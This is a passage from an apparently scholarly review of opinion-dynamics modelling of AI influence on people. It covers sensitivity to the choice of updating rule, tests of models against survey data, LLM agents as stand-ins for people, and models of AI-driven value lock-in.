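In the AI example, one process is how people react to what they hear, which includes the updating rule, susceptibility and the confidence bound. The other is their exposure to the AI, which consists only of $a$. The first-order index of the reaction process is 0.97 in both the extreme and the milder version. This index is the better measure of how much depends on people's reactions, because it doesn't depend on whether the modeller counts the confidence bound as part of the rule. However, it can't isolate the effect of choosing between rules, which the switch measures.

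First-order and total-order indices can rank processes differently, too. In the groundwater example, fixing the snowmelt process leaves an average variance of 0.75, compared with 1.77 for recharge and 1.93 for geology, so recharge ranks second by first-order index. It ranks last by total-order index because geology interacts strongly with snowmelt, while recharge hardly interacts with either.

Computing these indices takes many model runs. Yang and colleagues' basic method runs every sampled version of one process with every sampled version of the others, which took 216 million runs in the groundwater example, although the indices stabilized after several million. So many runs were feasible because a formula replaced the simulation, but few agent-based models are fast enough.

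### How much the weights matter

The 86% figure also depends on weighting the rules equally. The table shows the figure under other weights for the original three cases, with the AI out of range under bounded confidence.

| Weight of averaging | Weight of averaging with an anchor | Weight of bounded confidence | Average weight of the AI | Variance due to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.45 | 86% |
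| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 76% |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 26% |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.68 | 71% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |

Someone nearly certain of the anchored rule would conclude that the parameters matter most, while someone undecided between the other two rules would conclude that only the choice of rule matters. Each conclusion follows from that person's beliefs about the rules, and the calculation cannot show who is right.

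Even equal weights can favour one kind of rule, depending on how the modeller divides up the list. In a list of three rules, bounded confidence gets a third of the total weight, but it gets half if its Deffuant and Hegselmann-Krause versions are counted as separate rules.

Data can improve the weights through Bayes' theorem. If an experiment produced results eight times as likely under the anchored rule as under either of the others, equal weights would become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the updating rule's share would fall from 86% to 44%. There are already reasons to weight the rules unequally. Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the anchored rule partly because experiments and real-world data support it. But Flache and colleagues point out that a model that describes influence accurately in one setting may fail in another. Influence tends to be stronger face to face than through a computer, for example,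 so weights estimated from group discussions may not apply to conversations with an AI.

Weights are hard to estimate in hydrology too. Yang and colleagues did not base their weights on observations, and wrote that nobody had yet tried to estimate weights for individual processes from data. They also assumed that the choice of formula for one process is independent of the choice for another.

To illustrate the effect of weights, they change the weights of the two geology formulas from 0.5 each to 0.2 and 0.8. The variance left after fixing geology falls from 1.93 to 1.63, below the 1.77 for recharge, and they conclude that geology would become more important than recharge. However, they calculated the 1.77 with equal weights for geology. Recalculating it from their equations with the new weights gives about 1.4, so recharge remains more important. Changing one process's weights changes the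 indices of all the others, so a modeller has to recalculate them together.

### Parameters and time scales that do not match

Using a switch also assumes that the rules are comparable. Some parameters exist in only one rule, such as susceptibility in the anchored rule and the confidence bound in bounded confidence. A parameter that appears in every rule can still mean different things in different rules. Under averaging, $a$ is the AI's weight in a person's social input, but under argument exchange it determines how much of the total push comes from the AI.

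Mai, Craig and Tolson (2020), in *Simultaneously determining global sensitivities of model parameters and model structure*, showed that Baroni and Tarantola's method can produce errors when two sources of uncertainty share a parameter. The method prepares numbered sets of values for each source, so the shared parameter gets two values and one overwrites the other. In a test model with known indices, this made the method seriously underestimate the importance of one process. The three-rule example avoids the error because it draws $a$ once per run and uses it in whichever rule is selected.

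Mai and colleagues proposed blending the rival formulas instead of switching between them. At every time step, their model calculates the flow of water with each formula and takes a weighted average of the results. In a river model with 108 combinations of formulas, this needed 98.6% fewer runs than analysing every combination separately. The random numbers that set the blend of snow formulas had high indices, although one of those formulas had an index of zero because it has no parameters. Plain averaging is similar because the AI's weight never varies under that rule, but choosing the rule makes a large difference.

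Blending works less well for rival theories of influence. A mixture of plain averaging, with weight $v$, and the anchored rule is just another anchored rule, with a higher susceptibility:

$$s' = v + (1-v)\,s$$

With $v = 0.5$, $s = 0.5$ and $a = 0.1$, the new susceptibility is 0.75, and the AI's long-run weight is 0.075/0.325, or 0.23. Switching gives an average weight of about 0.55, because the weight is 1 under plain averaging and 0.09 under the anchored rule. If half the population follows each rule and everyone hears everyone equally, the average weight is again 0.23, because the people without an anchor keep hearing from people who have one. A modeller therefore has to say whether a weight of 0.5 on a rule means a 50% chance that everyone follows it, or that half of the people do.

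Time scales cause a similar difficulty. A step is a single meeting in Deffuant's model but a full round in Hegselmann and Krause's. Rules also take different times to reach their long-run result. With an AI share of 0.01, plain averaging takes 69 rounds to bring people halfway to the AI, whereas the anchored rule with $s = 0.5$ settles within a few rounds. After one round, the AI's average weight is 0.5 under plain averaging, 0.25 with an anchor and 0 under bounded confidence, and the rule accounts for 49% of the variance, compared with 86% in the long run. Modellers can make the comparison fairer by comparing the rules after the same number of days or conversations.

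### Rules missing from the list

The most serious objection is that nobody can list every possible rule. The between-rule variance covers only the rules on the list, so adding one can change both the size of the variance and the conclusion drawn from it.

Under repulsion, for instance, people who start at 0.2 move away from an AI at 0.9 until they reach the end of the scale at 0. This is a change of −0.2 across a gap of 0.7, which gives a weight of −0.29. If repulsion joins the three original rules, with all four weighted equally, the updating rule's share of the variance rises from 86% to 92%. More importantly, the claim that the AI never pushes people away from its position holds under all three original rules but fails under repulsion.

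Some rules do not produce comparable outputs. In the model from *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention* (Hata, Lambiotte and colleagues, 2025), people with similar opinions reinforce each other, and those who differ by more than a tolerance limit do not influence each other. Under some parameter values, the population may end up mostly on one side or split into two camps, depending on its starting opinions. If someone added an AI to this model, the AI's effect could depend on whether it tipped the population from one outcome to the other, which a single long-run weight would not describe.

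A longer list of rules does not solve the problem, because the rules may share an assumption that matters. Modellers can still avoid some of the difficulty by reporting results for each rule separately, without weights. Suppose the claim is that the AI eventually moves people at least halfway to its position. With an anchor, this requires $s \ge 1/(1+a)$, which holds for $1 - \ln 2$, or about 31%, of all combinations of $a$ and $s$. Under plain averaging the claim always holds, and under the milder version of bounded confidence it holds for 30% of the possible bounds. Whatever weights a reader gives these three rules, the probability of the claim lies between 30% and 100%. If the claim held in at least 95% of cases under every rule, disagreement about the weights would hardly affect the conclusion.

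Modellers can also search for a rule that overturns the conclusion, since a single counterexample refutes a general claim. But an unrestricted search always succeeds, because a modeller can invent people who do the opposite of whatever they hear. Flache and colleagues suggest a reasonable limit, which is that modellers should explain, from theory and evidence, why an assumption is plausible in the setting they are studying. Repulsion meets that standard better than an invented rule, since psychologists have proposed and tested it, though with mixed results.

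### Comparison with climate models

Climate scientists also compare forecasts from an ensemble of models. The spread between the models' average forecasts corresponds to the between-rule variance. But climate models share a large body of well-tested physics and differ mainly in how they represent processes such as cloud formation, while the updating rules differ in the mechanism itself, including whether people move towards or away from what they hear. Climate scientists can also check each model against long records of temperature and sea ice, which gives them some basis for trusting one more than another. Opinion modellers lack most of the data they would need for such checks.

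### What a robustness table should report

A robustness table presents these results so that readers can judge the rules for themselves. It should state the claim precisely, list the rules tried and the assumptions they share, and give the parameter region where the claim holds under each rule and the cases where it fails.

The claim here is again that an AI with a fixed position eventually moves the average opinion at least halfway to that position. The shared assumptions are:

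- Everyone starts at 0.2, and the AI stays at 0.9.
- Everyone gives the AI the same share $a$ of their social input, and hears everyone else equally.
- Nothing else affects opinions, which cannot go below 0 or above 1.
- There is no time limit.

| Updating rule | Final opinion | Where the claim holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.9 | Any AI share above 0 | Only if the AI share is 0 |
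| Averaging with an anchor | Between 0.2 and 0.9 | $s \ge 1/(1+a)$ | All other values, including every $s$ below 0.5 |
| Bounded confidence | 0.2 or 0.9 | Bound of at least 0.7 and an AI share above 0 | Any smaller bound |
| Repulsion | 0 | Nowhere | Every AI share |
| Argument exchange | 0 or 1 | AI share above 0.43 | AI share below 0.43 |

The threshold under argument exchange arises because people at 0.2 give each other arguments against, with a force of −0.3, while the AI gives arguments in favour, with a force of 0.4. The AI's arguments outweigh theirs only if $0.4a > 0.3(1-a)$, which requires a share $a$ above about 0.43. Below that share, people push each other down to 0.

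Changing a shared assumption can change several rows. If everyone starts at 0.5, the gap to the AI is only 0.4, so people who would have moved away from the AI's position move towards it instead. The claim then holds under repulsion for any AI share above 0. It also holds for any share above 0 under argument exchange, because people at the midpoint have no arguments against the AI's position. Bounded confidence requires a bound of only 0.4, and the condition for the anchored rule stays the same.

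The boundaries of these regions also need checking, since they are simple here only because everyone starts with the same opinion. In *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, Glass and Glass (2020) studied bounded confidence with two groups that never change their minds. They found that small parameter changes can determine which group attracts everyone else. All five rows assume that the AI's position stays fixed, so none tests an AI that learns from its users.

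## How well opinion models have been tested against data

The five updating rules in the robustness table predict different final opinions for the same people, and only data can show which rule, if any, describes a real population. Researchers have tested individual influence in experiments with some success, but opinion models have mostly done badly when compared with large surveys.

An opinion model can be compared with data in three ways, the first of which is calibration. Suppose a person whose opinion is 0.2 talks with a group whose average opinion is 0.6 and moves to 0.4. The anchored rule fits this change if the person's susceptibility $s$ is 0.5. This fit is weak evidence for the rule, because some value of $s$ would fit a move to any opinion between 0.2 and 0.6.

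The second is validation of the individual rule, which requires a new observation. If the person hears the same group again, the anchored rule predicts they will stay at 0.4, while plain averaging predicts a move to 0.5. The third is validation of the collective outcome, which means checking whether many people following the rule produce the distribution of opinions in a later survey. A correct individual rule can fail this test because the outcome also depends on who meets whom, how often, and what else happens in the meantime.

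Papers do not always use the words this way. Flache and colleagues call a model "calibrated" in a broad sense if its assumptions about individuals are based on psychological theory and evidence, even if none of its parameters were fitted to data.

### Models without data

In *Modelling Opinion Formation with Physics Tools*, the physicist Pawel Sobkowicz (2009) complained that too many papers on opinion modelling had no connection with reality. He listed 46 works and noted how each compared its results with real data. For 35 of them the entry is "none", including the papers that introduced the Deffuant and Hegselmann-Krause models and two of his own. Several of the exceptions used election results. He chose the works from his own small collection, so the proportion is only a rough guide to the field. He had also refereed a paper and asked for a closer link to observed behaviour. The revised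 version stated that the model was studied "because it is an interesting model" and omitted the few references to society that the original had contained.

Eight years later, Flache and colleagues found that the field still could not reliably explain or predict how influence would play out in a particular real setting. They blamed the shortage of empirical work and the large number of competing models, which leaves a modeller with many possible assumptions and few reasons to prefer one.

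Part of the explanation is that a simulation costs far less than a large social experiment. Opinions are also hard to measure. In these models, an "opinion" can stand for a belief, an attitude or a behaviour. Researchers cannot observe opinions directly, and what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they think. News and advertising influence people at the same time as their friends do, so a change between two surveys may not come from social influence.

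Opinion models are also hard to test because their time steps do not correspond to days or years. Sobkowicz asked whether people meet each other the thousands of times that simulations seem to require before opinions settle. If they don't, modellers should compare data with the early, unsettled part of a run, which most papers ignore.

The spacing of answers on a survey scale can change a model's prediction. Suppose three people hold opinions of 0.3, 0.55 and 0.8, and each repeatedly adopts the average of all opinions within 0.3 of their own. They reach consensus at 0.55. A second questionnaire, worded differently, also ranks the three people correctly but gives them the squares of those numbers, 0.09, 0.30 and 0.64. The third person is now out of range, so the first two meet at 0.20 and the third stays at 0.64. A researcher cannot tell from the answers which spacing is right. Carpentras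 and Quayle (2023) studied how such distortions affect the predictions of agent-based models.

### Experiments on individual influence

Averaging with an anchor has the best experimental support. Devia and Giordano (2022), in *A framework to analyze opinion formation models*, call it a notable exception to the general lack of testing, because researchers have validated it in numerous experiments with small and medium-size groups. In a small group, an experimenter can record everyone's initial opinion and control who hears whom. For a whole country, it is hard to collect reliable opinions at several points in time, and even harder to find out who influences whom.

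The evidence for repulsion is weaker. Early experiments suggested that people move away from the views of those they dislike or strongly disagree with, but later researchers criticized the methods of many of these studies. More recent experiments, designed to avoid the same weaknesses, did not find that dislike or disagreement consistently has this effect. According to Flache and colleagues, these results do not refute repulsion, which may require conditions such as strong emotion, a high personal stake in the issue, or hostility between groups.

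### Changes in the World Values Survey

To test collective outcomes, Devia and Giordano used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about every five years. They took 30 questions in 25 countries from the waves of about 2010, 2015 and 2020, which gave 675 distributions of answers per wave. They then sorted the distributions into five categories:

- perfect consensus, in which more than half of people give the same answer
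- consensus, in which more than half give approximately the same answer
- polarization, in which more than half belong to two distant groups
- clustering, in which more than half belong to two or more separate groups that do not count as polarized
- dissensus, in which answers are spread too widely for any of the other categories

A small example with four questions and 500 people shows how the comparison works. It uses a bounded confidence model with a bound of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, which equals 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

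| Question | Answers in 2010 | Model's prediction for 2015 | Answers in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect consensus | Perfect consensus | Clustering |
| 2 | Perfect consensus | Perfect consensus | Polarization |
| 3 | Polarization | Perfect consensus | Polarization |
| 4 | Clustering | Clustering | Dissensus |

The model was wrong about all four questions, while predicting no change would have been right about the third. Devia and Giordano chose this example only to illustrate their method, but the full data show a similar mismatch. About 45% of the distributions changed category between the first two waves and 44% between the last two, and they moved between categories in almost every possible way. The models produced far fewer kinds of change. Plain averaging led to perfect consensus in nearly every case, and bounded confidence with a bound of 0.7 did so in every case.

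With a bound of 0.1, no distribution changed category, probably because of the survey's scale. If its ten possible answers are spread evenly from −1 to 1, neighbouring answers are 0.22 apart, so people who gave different answers could not influence each other. The model in effect predicted that nothing would change, which was right for about 55% of the distributions.

Devia and Giordano wanted to know which kinds of change each model could produce, so they used artificial networks and, for two of the models, random weights, instead of fitting the models to the survey. Most of the models tended towards consensus, unlike the survey data, but the results do not show how well a calibrated model would perform. Devia and Giordano suggest that an anchor could reduce this tendency, but they did not test the anchored rule, which would have required a susceptibility value for each person.

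### A forecasting test with a no-change baseline

Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, calibrated their models and then tested them on later data. They acknowledge earlier attempts to connect models with evidence. For example, Gestefeld and Lorenz (2023) calibrated a model to survey distributions and to transitions between opinions, and Banisch and Shamon (2024) used survey experiments to validate argument exchange. Moor-Smith and Carpentras object that most such studies use methods tied to one model or one kind of data. Studies also tend to report an error without showing whether it is small enough to be useful, and they rarely try to predict later data.

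They tested four models:

- Deffuant's version of bounded confidence
- Hegselmann and Krause's version
- a model that Carpentras and other colleagues had derived from experimental data
- a model by Duggins in which people differ in their intolerance of other views, their commitment to their own, and their wish to conform

Each model's parameters were chosen to best fit the first part of a series of surveys. The model then started from the actual distribution of opinions in one survey and predicted the distribution in the next. The error $\Delta$ is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance people would have to move along the opinion scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one.

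To judge the size of the error, they compared it with the error of a baseline that always predicts no change. With $O_t$ for the real distribution in survey $t$ and $\hat O_t$ for the predicted one, the explained variance is:

$$V = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \Delta(O_t, \hat O_t)}{\sum_t \Delta(O_t, O_{t-1})}$$

A perfect model scores 1, a model that does as well as the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The denominator measures how much opinions actually changed, which Moor-Smith and Carpentras call the opinion drift. Despite its name, $V$ is a ratio of distances, not of variances like those in the Sobol indices.

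Suppose four people hold opinions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the next survey finds 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The baseline predicts no change, so its error is (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.05. A model in which everyone moves halfway to the average of 0.5 predicts 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. Its error is 0.15, so its score is 1 − 0.15/0.05 = −2. If people move only a tenth of the way, the score rises to −0.4. For any fraction $\mu$, the score is $-4\mu$, so calibration would set $\mu = 0$, meaning that nobody influences anyone. The calibrated model would then match the baseline exactly but explain nothing. Moor-Smith and Carpentras call this "freezing".

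### Simulated data and real surveys

Moor-Smith and Carpentras first tested their procedure on data generated by the models themselves, because a flaw in the procedure could also cause a bad score. Each model produced 100 artificial series, each with 1,000 agents and ten points in time, and the same model was then calibrated on the first five points. When opinions changed enough, the calibrated model predicted about as well as the same model with its true parameter values. This remained true under moderate random noise for three of the four models, although their scores fell as the noise increased.

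When opinions changed little, the baseline could beat even the model that had generated the data. If only one pair of people talk between two surveys, the baseline is wrong about that pair, but a simulation that picks pairs at random will probably choose a different pair and be wrong about both. Duggins's model scored below the baseline most often, in 72% of runs with the same parameter values that had produced the data. It draws new personalities for its agents in every run, so the same settings can lead to quite different results.

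When signals were weak or noisy, calibration set the models' parameters so that opinions barely changed. In bounded confidence models, it reduced the confidence bound almost to zero. In Deffuant's model and the experimentally derived one, it could also reduce the number of meetings, and in Duggins's model it could shorten the distance over which people hear each other.

For the real test, Moor-Smith and Carpentras used the European Social Survey, which has asked people in more than 30 countries about their attitudes every two years since 2002. They kept only questions on which answers had changed relatively much, with a total opinion drift of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. From these they selected six series:

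- trust in other people in Hungary
- happiness in Portugal
- religious belief in Portugal
- attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom
- trust in the United Nations in Slovenia
- satisfaction with democracy in Finland

No model consistently did better than the baseline in any of the tests. The scores were scattered around zero, and the calibrated parameters showed that opinions in most models had stopped changing. The model derived from experiments did no better than the others, so experimental support for a rule about individuals did not make the model more accurate for a whole country.

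### What could explain the failure

Moor-Smith and Carpentras conclude that real opinions do not seem to follow the dynamics of any of the four models, but they warn against extending this to all opinion models. The four did not include argument exchange or averaging with an anchor. Omitting averaging with an anchor is serious, given its record in experiments.

They also point out that their score favours models with predictable results. For example, the correct model of a fair die gives each number the same probability. If researchers test it by rolling a second die and comparing the two numbers, the results differ by 1.94 on average, while a model that wrongly predicts a 3 every time has an average error of only 1.5. Scoring the predicted probabilities instead of individual runs would avoid penalizing a model for representing real uncertainty.

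Another limitation is that the survey interviews different people in each round. Moor-Smith and Carpentras assume that large samples still represent the population well enough, and they argue that their procedure would have detected the right dynamics at a drift of 0.3. However, their simulations followed the same 1,000 agents from start to finish. A drift of 0.3 over the ten intervals between eleven survey rounds is 0.03 per interval. If each round interviewed 1,500 people whose answers were spread evenly over the scale, two rounds would differ by about 0.01 even if nobody's opinion had changed. No model can predict this sampling error, so a perfect score is impossible, but an error of that size would still leave most of the drift for a good model to explain.

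Repeated surveys of different people also miss changes that cancel out. If half a population is at 0.3 and half at 0.7 in two successive surveys, nobody may have moved, or everyone may have changed sides. The Wasserstein distance between the two opinion distributions is zero either way. Distinguishing these cases requires a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly.

### Models that explain possibilities

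Many modellers would say that their models were never meant to forecast. In *A Psychologically-Motivated Model of Opinion Change with Applications to American Politics*, Duggins (2017) set out to explain why societies keep a wide and continuous spread of opinions, when earlier models usually ended in consensus or a few uniform groups. In his model, people state opinions that are closer to or further from the opinions around them than their true opinions are. They move towards similar opinions and away from very different ones, and people with extreme views change less. His "susceptibility" is close to the opposite of $s$, because a higher value makes people with strong opinions harder to influence.

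Duggins fitted the model to a survey of Americans' positions on twelve political issues. The model reproduced distributions of several shapes, for example on gun control and affirmative action, but was less accurate on abortion and immigration. It also reproduced the gradual spread of Americans towards consistently liberal or conservative positions between 1994 and 2014. He chose the parameter values by searching for a good match to the same data, so these results are calibration in the terms used here. He describes them as an "existence proof" that the model can generate realistic patterns, and says they do not show that it can predict opinion change precisely.

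Some questions can be answered with a single plausible model that produces the outcome. Abelson asked what one must assume to obtain lasting division, and Duggins's model gives a possible answer, even though it later failed to forecast European surveys. But several models already offer explanations of lasting division, and a possible explanation may not be the correct one.

Showing how AI affects opinions requires more than showing that an effect is possible, but it may not require a forecast. Doctors cannot predict when a particular smoker will fall ill, yet they know that smoking makes illness more likely. Similarly, a model might correctly estimate how much an AI system shifts opinions but fail to predict the next survey because it omits the effects of elections and wars. A claim about AI still needs a test comparable to the one doctors used when they compared smokers with non-smokers.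 The no-change baseline can't provide that test, because it predicts that no AI system will ever have an effect.

### Language models as substitutes for people

Some researchers hope to make up for the lack of human data by letting language models talk to each other. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents run by the same language model different initial attitudes towards a fictional person called Noah. The agents exchanged short messages for 20 rounds, and software scored how positive or negative each message was. The researchers then fitted plain averaging and averaging with an anchor to the scores. Plain averaging fitted agents run by DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly, but those run by Mistral Large much less closely.

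The good fits are weak evidence for the averaging rule, even as a description of language models. In every round, the instructions told the agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average. Plain averaging also has 20 adjustable weights for five agents, and its reported fit comes from the same conversations used to set those weights. Those conversations contain only 95 changes of opinion per group.

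The fits for the two rules are not directly comparable either. Averaging with an anchor includes plain averaging as the special case $s = 1$, so on the same data it should fit at least as well. But it fitted worse for all five language models, because He and colleagues tested it on separate conversations in which the agents also saw their initial opinions.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, compared several rules on the same conversations and tested them on conversations they had not used for fitting. Groups of 30 agents, run by Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. The most complete rule was:

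$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{self}}\,x_i(t) + \lambda_{\text{neigh}} \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \lambda_0\,x_i(0) + \lambda_b\,b$$

The four λ weights add up to 1 and apply to the agent's current opinion, its neighbours' opinions, its initial opinion, and a fixed position $b$ that depends on the language model and the topic. In this version, agents could also give more weight $w_{ij}$ to neighbours who agreed with them.

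Including the fixed position made by far the largest difference, reducing the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. Plain averaging and averaging anchored to the initial opinion fitted almost equally well, because the initial opinion never had a weight above 0.04. Giving like-minded neighbours extra weight made little difference. In several cases, a rule with no influence between agents made the best predictions.

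The fitted weights imply an even stronger effect in the long run. Once opinions settle, the weight of $b$ in every agent's opinion is $\lambda_b/(\lambda_0 + \lambda_b)$, regardless of the network. For Gemma 3 on gun control, this is 0.1715/0.1732, or 99%, even though these agents gave their neighbours more weight, relative to the fixed position, than any others did. Their neighbours were moving towards the same position, so their influence did not keep opinions apart. Across the nine combinations of model and topic, the figure ranges from 88% to 100%. A simulation of a divided town using such agents would therefore tend to produce agreement on the language model's position as an artifact.

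These agents also seem to lack the mechanism best supported by experiments on people, a lasting attachment to one's initial opinion. The comparison is indirect, because the human and artificial groups had different tasks. The results may also depend on the instructions, which kept reminding agents of their assigned position, and on how the researchers measured opinions. The three language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond more to what others write. Probine and colleagues caution against using language models in place of people without independent validation. Researchers therefore still need human data to check whether the agents behave like people.

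### Different rules that fit the same data

The fixed position $b$ enters the equation in the same way as an AI's fixed position $p$ in the anchored rule. $b$ represents a tendency inside the agent and $p$ represents an outside source, but opinion data alone cannot distinguish between them.

The same ambiguity can affect a study of people who use AI. Suppose two people with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 start using an AI assistant whose position is 0.5. A year later they are at 0.35 and 0.65. Three explanations fit these observations exactly:

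| Explanation | After one year | After two years | After two years, if the AI is withdrawn after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people move halfway to their shared average each year | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.425 and 0.575 | 0.425 and 0.575 |
| Each moves halfway to the AI's position each year and ignores the other | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.425 and 0.575 | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| They average with each other but keep an anchor, with $s = 0.5$ | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.35 and 0.65 |

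A second year of observation distinguishes the anchored rule from the other two. More years of data would not distinguish the first two explanations from each other while the AI remains in use, because the two people's average stays at the AI's position. But the AI is responsible for the change only under the second explanation. A platform that withdrew the assistant to preserve disagreement would succeed under that explanation and make no difference under the others.

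Robustness analysis cannot choose between the three rules. All three produce the same robust result, a fall in the gap between the two people from 0.6 to 0.3 in the first year, but this does not reveal the cause. Models can also give the same result because they share an untested assumption. Most of the models that Devia and Giordano examined tend towards consensus, and someone who compared the models only with one another might have concluded that societies do too. Even philosophers who accept agreement among models as evidence require separate support for the core assumptions the models share.

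An experiment could provide that support. Researchers could find many pairs of people like these and withdraw the assistant from a random half after the first year. If people influence each other without an anchor, both halves will keep converging. If the AI is responsible, only the pairs that still use it will keep converging. If people have anchors, neither half will.

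## What models show about AI and value lock-in

Without experiments like the one just described, forecasts of how AI will affect people's values over decades rest largely on models. One such forecast is that people and AI systems will learn from each other in a feedback loop that keeps beliefs or values from changing. Three recent papers model versions of this loop. In one, a population becomes certain of something false. In another, people's values lag behind changing conditions. In the third, people stop producing the knowledge that would correct their beliefs. Agreement among the models supports the forecast only if a structure they share produces the same result in all of them.

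### Confidence from repeated evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) formally defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. Its model has $N$ agents, one AI and $N-1$ users, that all estimate the same unknown number $\mu$. In every round, each agent measures $\mu$ with a random error of variance $\sigma^2$.

Each user has two estimates. The private estimate $\hat\mu$ is the average of the user's own measurements, and its precision (one divided by its variance) is $c_t = t/\sigma^2$ after $t$ rounds. The overall estimate $\hat\nu$ combines the private one with what the AI reports. The AI in turn learns from the users' overall estimates. With $\tau_U$ for each user's trust in the AI and $\tau_A$ for the AI's trust in each user, the precisions of the overall estimates are:

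$$q^{\text{user}}_{t+1} = c_{t+1} + \tau_U\, q^{\text{AI}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{AI}}_{t+1} = c_{t+1} + \tau_A \sum_{\text{users}} q^{\text{user}}_t$$

A user's new overall estimate is the average of their private estimate and the AI's, weighted by the two terms in the left equation. Trust is the fraction of another party's stated precision that the user counts. At a trust of 1, the user counts all of the AI's stated precision, and at 0.11 they count 11% of it.

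Adding precisions is correct if the two sources are independent. In this model they are not, because the AI's report already includes what the users told it. Suppose one user makes a single measurement with a precision of 1, the AI has no data of its own, and the two trust each other fully. The AI adopts the user's estimate. The user hears it, mistakes it for independent confirmation, and now has a precision of 2. The AI learns this more confident estimate and repeats it, which raises the user's precision to 3, even though there has still been only one measurement.

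With more users, each round trip through the AI multiplies the repeated evidence by

$$r = (N-1)\,\tau_A\,\tau_U$$

If $r$ is below 1, the repeats add up to a finite total, $1 + r + r^2 + \ldots = 1/(1-r)$. If $r$ is above 1, they grow exponentially, while real evidence grows only linearly. New measurements then lose almost all their weight, and the population settles on an estimate that differs from the truth. With 100 users, one AI and both trust values at 0.11, $r$ is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, so false beliefs persist. Qiu and colleagues confirmed the threshold in simulations, where beliefs approached the truth at $r = 0.9$ and converged on false values at $r = 1.1$.

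"False" here means only that the belief never becomes exactly right. Suppose that only the 100 users take measurements and $r$ is 1.21. The first ten rounds then carry about 61% of the weight in the final belief, and all rounds after the 25th carry about 9%. But the first ten rounds contain 1,000 measurements, whose errors mostly cancel. The final belief is typically wrong by 0.022$\sigma$, which is as accurate as an ordinary average of about 2,100 measurements. The permanent error is much larger if early users share a bias or if the AI starts out confident of something false, because later evidence can no longer correct these mistakes.

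The printed theorem uses the wrong symbol for the estimate that fails to converge to the truth. It uses $\hat\mu$, the average of a user's own measurements, which converges however much the user trusts the AI. The proof in the appendix defines the error as $\hat\nu - \mu$, so the theorem concerns the overall estimate, $\hat\nu$. Every user in a locked-in population therefore still has a private estimate that keeps improving, but gives it almost no weight because the AI appears much more certain.

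### A limit on trust

In the averaging rules described earlier, the weights an agent gives to others add up to 1. Trust has no such limit in this model. Suppose each party's total trust in others cannot exceed 1. The AI listens to $N-1$ users, so $(N-1)\tau_A \le 1$. Each user listens only to the AI, so $\tau_U \le 1$. Therefore:

$$r = \bigl[(N-1)\,\tau_A\bigr] \times \tau_U \le 1$$

Lock-in requires $r$ to be above 1, which never happens, whatever the number of users. In the example, the AI's trust in each user could be at most 0.01, so $r$ would be at most 0.11 if users still trusted the AI at 0.11. Lock-in can't occur in any other network either, because the factor by which repeated evidence grows per round can't exceed the largest total trust that any agent places in others.

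The cap isn't obviously realistic. A statistician with 100 independent measurements should give them 100 times the weight of one, whereas an AI with capped trust gives 100 users the weight of one. The cap prevents lock-in by discarding good evidence along with the repeats. It can also fail if users consider the AI more reliable than their own judgement, which the model represents as a trust above 1. If the AI's total trust is 1 and users' trust is 1.3, then $r$ is 1.3 and lock-in returns.

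However, trust in each member of a group probably falls as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, noting that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. The result depends on how fast trust falls. If the AI's trust in each user is $1/(N-1)$, then $r$ equals the users' trust in the AI and does not depend on group size. If it is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, then $r$ keeps growing, and with a user trust of 0.11 it passes 1 at 83 users. How fast an AI's trust falls depends on whether training treats each additional user who agrees as further evidence or averages over users. The conclusion that moderate trust is enough for lock-in therefore rests on an assumption about how trust changes with group size, which varying the trust parameters in a small group would not reveal.

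The appendix extends the theorem to trust that differs between users and changes slowly over time, but $r$ must stay above 1 by a fixed margin. If trust drops enough to push $r$ below 1, the false belief is reversible. For example, if users in the example lower their trust to 0.08 after 100 rounds, $r$ falls to 0.88 and the inflated confidence shrinks by 12% per round trip. After about 100 more rounds, the accumulated measurements outweigh it.

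The model also assumes that the true value never changes and that every agent knows this. An agent that allows for change has to add some variance to every past estimate, so its precision has an upper limit instead of growing without bound. New evidence then always keeps at least a minimum weight, and the false belief fades at any level of trust.

### One hundred language-model agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum for debating contested views, such as whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her own ideals by not retiring after a cancer diagnosis. In each round, a person told the authority their belief. The authority, which also saw other people's beliefs, stated its own, and the person updated theirs according to an assigned level of trust.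 Another model placed the beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1.

Beliefs about Ginsburg began in two camps with a mean near 0.5 and converged near 0.9 after 200 rounds. In all eight runs, which had different topics and starting beliefs, the groups converged near 0.1 or 0.9.

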